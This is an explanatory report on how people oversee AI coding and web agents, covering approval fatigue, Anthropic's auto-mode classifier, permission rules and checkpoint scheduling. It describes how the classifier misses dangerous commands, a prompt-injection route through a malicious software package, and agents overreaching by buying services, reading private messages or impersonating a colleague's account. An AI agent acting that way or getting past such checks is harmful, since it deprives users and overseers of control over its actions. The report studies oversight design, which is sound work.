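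Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because a programmer who has turned the prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing one. But people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading of the same data, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Either way, watching an agent that seldom goes wrong exposes people to the vigilance decrement.

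### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured the catch rate separately, in an experiment for its August announcement in which the paid testers described in the first section caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

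Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

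Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' review would have stopped only six more, because testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to know how well the figure applies to real work. The testers had no files of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could cause real harm, so a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

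Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could safely do without prompts. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. In a separate test in March, on its employees' ordinary work, Anthropic found that an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%.

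Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. For example, careful testers might catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%, however long they work. If 60% of the testers who saw the command early were careful, that group would catch 17%. If only hasty testers got through 50 prompts, the later group would catch 5%. Sessions with many prompts may also have involved different kinds of work.

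Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate. More breaks might have brought the later rate back up to 17%, but that would still be too low for the invoice agent, which needs a catch rate of 25% for asking to break even. Many testers may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or may not have understood the commands.

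Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model assessed how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those working on important systems may have preferred manual approval. Their sessions would then have serious accidents more often even if manual review was no worse than auto mode.

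### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Business customers who reached Claude Code by other routes still had to turn it on, but the company planned to make it their default too. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

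Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was largely persuaded by Anthropic's case for the change. On his blog on 8 August, the day after the announcement, he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would never produce safe behaviour, though he pointed out that auto mode still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An outside company hired by Anthropic had made 720 such attacks on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking tool that secretly steals data, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

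Vonk, who had already been using auto mode by choice, had reservations about the change in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) because a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. The same was true of the previous default, manual approval, and a quarter of sessions were starting with no checks while it was in place.

### Habituation or justified trust?

Programmers also review code that an agent has already written. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, an agent can submit a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. A reviewer may approve it, ask for changes or just leave comments. The 400 people in *Habituation at the Gate* reviewed agents' pull requests 11,429 times during seven months of 2025, at least ten times each. The paper puts each reviewer's work in order, divides it into tenths and combines the results:

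| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The change was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

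Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, rather than simply becoming habituated and approving code they would once have questioned. All four agents that the paper analyses separately received updates during 2025. If the share of good pull requests rose from 28% to 42%, the approval rate of a reviewer who never made a mistake would rise by the same amount.

The paper favours habituation as the explanation for rising approvals mainly because comments fell at the same time, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. It argues that people who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. This isn't convincing, since reviewers mostly comment on things that need fixing, so better code would get fewer comments even if they inspected it just as closely. Someone with good evidence that an agent is reliable may also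 be right to check its work less.

A comparison with code written by people rules out a general drop in reviewers' standards. In January, reviewers approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of human ones in the same repositories. By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was ten percentage points higher than for human ones. This could be either because reviewers had grown careless about agents' code or because the agents had improved.

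Approval rates followed each person's experience more closely than the date, which is the best evidence that the reviewers changed. Better agents should have raised everyone's approval rate at about the same time. But people who work with an agent for months also learn which jobs to give it and how to describe them, so their pull requests may have improved. The paper has no measure of code quality that could show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to count the faults later found in approved code, or plant known faults and see who catches them.

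Some programmers say they have become less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Most (77%) said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain greater system privileges. Such selective attention would be sensible, since it saves effort on harmless prompts. But Anthropic's testers missed most clearly dangerous commands, so it would be risky to rely on what people say they do.

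### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If people do become less reliable as requests accumulate, an agent that asks more often can be less safe, as in the example of the 1,000 invoice payments. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many difficult cases. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they need a person's approval or should not run at all. A language model gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest are escalated to a simulated reviewer.

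The reviewer's probability of stopping a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with every request until the 65th, and stays at 20% from there on.

The best policy for this reviewer was to escalate 64% of the actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. At the lower rate, some dangerous actions ran without review, but the reviewer was more reliable on those they saw. The formula gives an average reliability of about 65% over 80 requests and 48% over 125.

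Extra requests do harm here because the reviewer is more tired when later ones arrive. Suppose the agent adds one request while the reviewer is still fresh, in a session long enough to wear the reviewer out completely. The reviewer is then two percentage points less reliable on each of forty later requests. If a share *d* of those requests is dangerous, the reviewer will miss 0.02 × 40 × *d*, or 0.8 × *d*, more dangerous actions on average. The extra request makes up for this only if its own probability of being dangerous is greater than 0.8 × *d*. An agent should therefore leave out requests that are much less risky than the ones it expects to make later, even if answering them takes the person no time.

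Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and notes that the peak in safety below full escalation follows directly from that assumption. Unlike the simulated reviewer, Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Real reviewers might also recover after a break, or read more carefully after finding a problem. The simulation shows that much depends on the shape of the decline, which nobody has yet measured for people who review agents' actions.

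It also treats each action as either dangerous or safe, although people may disagree about which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Rules written in advance

Users can avoid some prompts by setting rules for what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering messages and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions were overreach: they went beyond what the task required, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or read private messages.

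One group had to approve or deny every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight of the actions and sent the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group made rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model chose what to ask | Made their own rules |
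|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including making rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who made their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. "Allow" rules automatically let through only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

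Selection explains part of their high approval rate, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer those prompts. Selection doesn't explain the overall result, which includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had set rules felt protected by them and took less care with each prompt.

After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable. Yan also added participants to the rule-making group after the initial random assignment. Overreach can also be welcome. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who approves a lounge pass may want one.

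The day had only 18 actions, too few for much fatigue to develop. A rule only has to be made once, so over months it could save far more time than it did here. But a rule that lets an agent act without asking can be as dangerous as one that makes it ask every time, as with the Claude Code users who let their agents run any Python script.

### Approving plans and finished work

A person could instead approve the agent's plan without approving each step, so that one decision covers many actions. Claude Code users are willing to reject plans, which suggests that they don't treat approval as a formality. But a plan can still mislead them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent may depart from its plan when a command fails, and a plan to install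 software can look sensible even when the software is malicious.

Reviewing the finished work avoids this problem because the person can see what changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command did and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, they thought the damage was part of the job, but YoloFS still held the changes back so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer decisions from the user than an ordinary system, and the agents succeeded just as often.

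This lowers *L*, the loss from an error, because the user can discard a bad change before it takes effect. But restoring the files does not help if an agent reads a password and sends it to someone else, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Users may also pay no more attention to a long list of changes than to a long series of prompts. Whether to review work only at the end or at points along the way depends on how quickly errors build up.

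*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends combining these methods, with people making decisions at set points chosen by how risky an action is and how easily it can be reversed. It would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That is reasonable only if someone checks the agents' work well enough to know they are reliable, and a 97% approval rate cannot establish their reliability.

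### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode removes most prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the classifier doesn't review file reads or edits within the project. For riskier actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons more carefully before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something dangerous.

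When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. A false alarm therefore makes the agent try once more, and the programmer may never hear about it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the programmer.

The March version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

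These errors support Wang and colleagues' argument that human judgement remains indispensable because a user's request often leaves out information that no model can supply. They also warn that an attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the model that guards it. In support, they noted in April 2026 that no product they surveyed relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Claude Code's classifier now does much of this checking by default, but it still lacks any information the user didn't provide.

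The classifier saves a lot of time when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. At the error rates from March, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person with the testers' catch rate would stop one or two and spend more than eight hours answering prompts, at three seconds each. A careful expert might do better than the classifier, and Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, but hardly anyone could review 10,000 commands that carefully.

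A programmer could review just the 48 blocked commands. About one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, so each review would be far more worthwhile. But the programmer could also overrule the classifier when it was right. In Yan's experiment, the AI model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code now has a category of actions, such as sending private code to an outside service, that the classifier is designed never to approve. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

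### Giving a reason before approving

Mitchell and colleagues want to make approval require more thought. At important moments, the system would display a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before accepting an answer. In some cases, people would also record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it could not influence them.

Having to write a reason could raise the catch rate by preventing programmers from approving a command with one careless click. It would also make each request take longer. At 30 seconds per reason, a programmer would spend 83 hours on the 10,000 commands in the example, but only 24 minutes on the 48 that the classifier blocked. The proposal is therefore practical only if something else first removes most of the prompts. Even then, people who write reasons all day may start to paste in the same sentence. Mitchell and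 colleagues did not test the idea, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If a reviewer missed one, the employer could arrange a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors would let an employer directly measure the catch rate, *h*, for its own staff on their own work, and see whether it falls as requests accumulate. They might also keep reviewers alert, as practice with frequent signals does. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers who feared this might start refusing harmless actions to be safe, which would raise the cost *M* × *f* of wrongly overruling the agent.

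## How often a multi-step agent should stop for confirmation

A programmer who reviews an agent's work only at the end may find that a mistake in the second step has spoiled everything after it. Reviewing each step would catch the mistake sooner, but it takes time even when nothing is wrong and can lead to approval fatigue. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated where an agent should stop for confirmation so that a task is finished correctly in the least time. Horvitz's model dealt with one decision at a time, but in a multi-step task each unchecked step adds to the work that an earlier error may have ruined.

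### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. The participants checked every step of the first task for practice and only the final result of the others. When something was wrong, they usually went through the same four stages, and the model accounts for the time each stage takes.

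| Stage | What happens | Time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The user compares the result with what they asked for | One check |
| Diagnose | The user looks through the steps in order until they find the first wrong one | Inspection time for each step viewed |
| Correct | The user tells the agent how to fix the mistake | One explanation |
| Redo | The agent repeats the wrong step and those after it | Running time for each step repeated |

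If the user checks after ten steps and the first error was in the seventh, the user inspects seven steps to find it and the agent repeats four.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and corrected an error in 33. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants could take over at any time, but six said this left them unsure when to look.

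### Working backwards from the last step

Let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the expected time still to come if the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *A* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*<sub>*m*</sub> × [*D*<sub>*m*</sub> + *K*<sub>*m*</sub> + *R*<sub>*m*</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The user always spends *c* on the check. With probability *A*, all the steps since the last check are right, and the expected remaining time is *V*(*j*), given the best choice of later checks. The sum covers the cases where a step went wrong. For each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, *P*<sub>*m*</sub> is the probability that *m* was the first wrong one. In that case the user spends *D*<sub>*m*</sub> diagnosing the error and *K*<sub>*m*</sub> correcting it, and the agent spends *R*<sub>*m*</sub> redoing the work. The calculation then continues from step *m* − 1, the last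 one known to be right, because the repeated steps can go wrong again.

The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the task because it takes the same time under every schedule. Correction time doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, since someone has to correct each error no matter when they find it.

Each value of *V* depends mostly on later ones, so the solution starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check. Zhou and colleagues give a five-step example with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

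When only step 5 is left, the user has to check after it. This takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance of spending two more on diagnosis and redoing and then being back in the same position. The expected time therefore satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*), which gives 1.5 units. When steps 4 and 5 are left, checking after each takes 3.1 units on average and checking only after step 5 takes 2.4, so the single check is better. Continuing back to the start gives this schedule:

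| Next step to run | Next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The early check makes sense because the first two steps have only a 49% chance of both being right. If that check shows step 2 was wrong, the agent repeats it and the next check comes after step 3. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

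### A square-root rule

A rougher, illustrative calculation that is not from the paper gives a rule that is easier to use. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, diagnosis takes *d* seconds per step, and redoing the work takes *r* seconds per step.

If the user checks every *n* steps, checking costs *c* / *n* seconds per step. An error is equally likely anywhere in the interval, so the user looks through about half of it on average and the agent repeats about half. Errors therefore cost about *e* × *n* × (*d* + *r*) / 2 seconds per step. The total is smallest when these two costs are equal, which happens at

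*n* = √(2*c* / (*e* × (*d* + *r*))).

With *c* = 10 seconds, *e* = 0.02 and *d* + *r* = 10 seconds, the best interval is 10 steps. At that interval, checking and errors each add an average of one second per step. If the agent makes a quarter as many errors, the best interval doubles to 20 steps.

The exact interval matters little. In the original example, checking every 5 or every 20 steps raises the overhead from 2 seconds per step to 2.5. A designer who misjudges the error rate by a factor of four will set the interval wrong by a factor of two, which adds only 25% to the overhead.

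Even a user who follows the best schedule will see errors less often as agents improve, which may make the remaining errors harder to notice. If an agent makes mistakes on 2% of steps and the user checks every 10 steps, about 18% of checks reveal a mistake. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and the user checks every 20 steps, about 10% do.

The formula should include only the part of *c* that doesn't depend on the length of the interval between checks. If a check took two seconds per step, with no fixed time per check, waiting would save no checking time, and the user might as well check every step.

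Engineers use nearly the same rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) traces their rule to a 1974 article by Young. According to the paper, the rule holds only if the time between failures is long compared with the time needed to save, and it assumes that the failure rate and the save time are constant.

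Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, show that the 2 under the square root disappears if nobody diagnoses the error and the agent repeats the whole interval. This would shorten the interval in the example from 10 steps to about 7. They tested this version of the rule on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps and a computer program as the checker. When each check was counted as 1, 4 and 16 steps, the best of the intervals they tested were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. However, the model's error rate varied sharply within a chain, so a constant *e* did not accurately describe even this simple task.

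### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with checking only at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised an agent in three kinds of task. Each person did each kind once under both conditions, for six trials that each contained an error. The two versions of a task had the error at the same point but differed in content, such as shopping for office supplies in one and fitness equipment in the other. A seventh trial had no error, so that people would not expect one every time.

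| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 16% |

On average, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Most participants (81%) preferred them, 15% preferred a single check at the end, and 4% had no preference. Each check was also faster because users had fewer steps to think about.

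Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The study tested real users with a simulated agent. A web page displayed stored screenshots and a message that the agent was working, and the researchers had chosen the errors in advance. All six trials in the main comparison contained an error, which favours intermediate checks because they only add time to a run without one. If checks save 36 seconds in a run with an error and add 20 seconds in a run without one, they save time overall only when more than about 36% of runs contain an error.

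The assumed success rates imply that about two-thirds of runs would go wrong. This matched the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues cite for agents up to 2025, but it is out of date. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 65 of 70 chains (93%) of 16 dependent maths problems in a single call, whereas an agent with the per-step success rate assumed for *Overcooked* would finish 16 steps correctly only 31% of the time. Maths problems differ from shopping sites, but a large improvement in reliability would change the advice. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule at 99% success per step is a single check at the end. Intermediate checks are therefore likely to be most useful for tasks much longer than those in the experiment.

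Participants also had nothing else to do while they waited. The agent's running time made up 78% of the total, and someone at work would probably spend it on another task, which each check would then interrupt. If a check takes 100 seconds instead of 10, including the time the user needs to find their place again in the other task, the best interval in the square-root example rises from 10 steps to about 32. Redoing work also takes less of the user's time if they don't have to wait for it.

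In further simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with ones that place checks at random. Theirs took slightly less time than the best random schedule in all three tasks. The simulations used the same assumptions as the model, so they confirm the calculation but are not evidence of how people behave.

### Errors that users miss

The model assumes that a user who checks will recognise any error. In the eight-person study, participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Some errors were ambiguous, such as a hotel that cost slightly more than necessary but had better transport.

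Some errors are hard to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed. When the defect was silent and the code still passed the available checks, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

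With a catch rate of *h*, the square-root rule becomes

*n* = √(*c* / (*e* × (*d* + *r*) × (1/*h* − 1/2))).

At *h* = 0.5, the best interval in the example falls from 10 steps to about 6, so an unreliable checker should check more often if each check is an independent chance to notice the error. However, someone who has mistaken a silent defect for correct code will probably do so again, and more frequent checks may also lower *h*. Running a better test would then help more than asking the same person again.

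### Errors that carry forward

The model also assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) supports this for many failures. The researchers had an AI model trace the origins of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and in 74 of them the agents kept and reused the faulty information. In the larger of the two collections they studied, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, where intermediate checks save the most time.

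This does not prove that early steps are riskier. The AI model recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, and the first of several errors tends to come early even if every step is equally risky. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents noticed and repaired. If a designer knows which steps are risky, the full model can use a different success rate for each step and place more checks around the unreliable ones.

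In some tasks, errors do not carry forward. If the invoice agent enters one amount wrongly in a spreadsheet, the other entries may still be right. The agent then has to redo only that entry, however long the interval, so *r* drops out of the square-root rule. In the example, where *d* = 2 seconds and *r* = 8, this raises the best interval from 10 steps to about 22. Two participants in the study of eight people fixed such an error themselves instead of asking the agent to repeat the work.

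Telling an agent to start again from the last good step may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. A user can prevent this by explaining the mistake, but only if they recognise that the plan was wrong and not just the step where the problem appeared.

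### Steps that do not stay verified

In the model, a confirmed step is never revisited. This is reasonable for a finished image edit, but a hotel room can sell out between the check and the booking, and a coding agent can break a file in step 12 that was correct in step 3. Wrongly approving a step also makes later diagnosis harder, because the search begins after the last confirmed step and misses the real cause.

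A final check of the whole result would catch some of these problems. But it would take longer than the model allows for, because the user would have to review more than the changes since the last checkpoint.

### When redoing is impossible

A schedule that minimises time can be dangerous when the agent takes an irreversible action. Suppose the invoice agent's fourth step is to send $500 to a supplier, and each step has a 2% chance of being wrong. The square-root rule from the example puts the first check after step 10, when the money has already been sent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking at this stage notifies the user but gives them no control over the action.

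There is a 7.8% chance that at least one of the first four steps is wrong. If an error would lose the $500, having a bookkeeper review the payment before it goes out and catch 90% of errors prevents an average loss of about $35. At $50 an hour, a ten-second check costs 14 cents. The time-based model counts only the time spent finding the error and repeating the work. Repeating four steps at ten seconds each would cost 56 cents if the bookkeeper had to do it, so the model leaves out nearly all of the loss.

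Redoing work can add to the damage. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents restored to an earlier state repeated completed actions, including payments. They also describe a simulated company in which an agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. The agent changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A check after ten steps could have ended the wait, but restoring the agent's own state would not have undone the name change or recalled the message.

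Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest accounting for money and risk as well as the time spent redoing work, and studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. A designer could first place these checks immediately before the actions concerned, then use the time-based model to place any others in between.

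### Predicting when a user will step in

A schedule based on error rates does not account for which decisions a particular user wants to make. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, tried to predict this from people's behaviour. For their dataset, CowCorpus, 20 people each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or take over from at any time. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest.

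People stepped in to correct errors, but also to help with awkward web pages or to express preferences they had not stated earlier. Someone might ask for toothpaste and think about the brand only when the agent was about to choose one, and the success rate of the agent's steps would not predict that intervention.

Guo and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users hardly ever intervened, and "hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users made brief, selective interventions and handed control back, while "takeover" users usually stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Because there were only 20 participants and the number of groups was set at four, the groups are better seen as descriptions than as established types.

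The researchers then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, leaving out the hands-off group. They report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the untrained models had been very inaccurate. The best trained model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a model that always predicts no intervention. The trained model predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data and gave 8 false alarms. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, predicted 21 of them but gave about 74 false alarms.

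Even so, people seemed to like an agent that used such predictions to decide when to ask. Sixteen people rated it an average of 36.8% higher than participants had rated the original agent. Only four of them had used both, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two agents. The ratings covered things like effort, control and apparent speed, so they don't show whether users caught more errors.

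A model that predicts when users will intervene can also miss steps where they should. If users overlook silent defects, those steps are recorded in the training data as having no intervention, and an agent that learns from them will not ask there. An agent that matched its requests to a hands-off user's habits would almost never ask, however many mistakes it made.

The user intervened at 50% of the steps where the trained model predicted an intervention, compared with 15% of steps overall. Where it predicted none, the user intervened at 12% of steps. An agent could therefore use these predictions to add checks to a schedule, but a prediction of no intervention would be little reason to skip one.

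## Several AI agents sharing one person's attention

A person who no longer has to check an agent's every step can start a second agent while the first one works, and then a third. Each new agent sends that person more requests for help. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that more than 10% of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

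Among people who used Codex or ChatGPT over a 28-day period, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts and 17.3% of those with company accounts used Codex. Almost all of OpenAI's staff use it every week, and the heaviest users delegate, monitor and review several streams of work in parallel. Johnston and colleagues consider OpenAI atypical because its staff know the models well and face no limits on how much they use them.

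Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at the company were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour employees worked. In the company's research groups the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

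That 80% isn't necessarily a problem, because an idle agent does little harm unless someone needs its work, and the waiting time may include sessions that employees leave open over lunch. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

Reading a week of their own agents' output would take employees an estimated 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers need a way to know which agents to look at. The agents' own requests are a poor guide. One engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that an agent asks for help with a juice box as urgently as it would for a bleeding finger. Employees have responded by building tools to manage the agents, including an agent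 that triages other agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this kind of "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%.

### Search, work or ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example of two coding agents with questions for the same person. One is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone determines when a business day ends. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer might already be in the project's records, so each agent could check there before asking.

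Wang and colleagues model this choice by dividing time into periods. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and go on searching or working until the answer comes. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability, and then answers at most one question. A central program makes all these choices for all the agents, and tries to minimise the total of four costs:

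| Cost | When it arises | Size in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every period in which a task is unfinished | 1 |
| Search | Every search | 0.1 |
| Notification | Every question sent | Varies |
| Answer | Every question the person answers | 1 |

A search can realistically cost a tenth as much as an answer. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word. A search that reads 50,000 tokens therefore costs $0.25, while three minutes of the bookkeeper's time cost $2.50.

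The same prices give a rough estimate of how much of an agent's running cost is spent on people. Suppose the invoice agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 20,000 for each invoice, which costs $2.60. The bookkeeper's time then makes up about half of the total running cost if the agent asks one question about every invoice, and about 9% if it asks about one invoice in ten.

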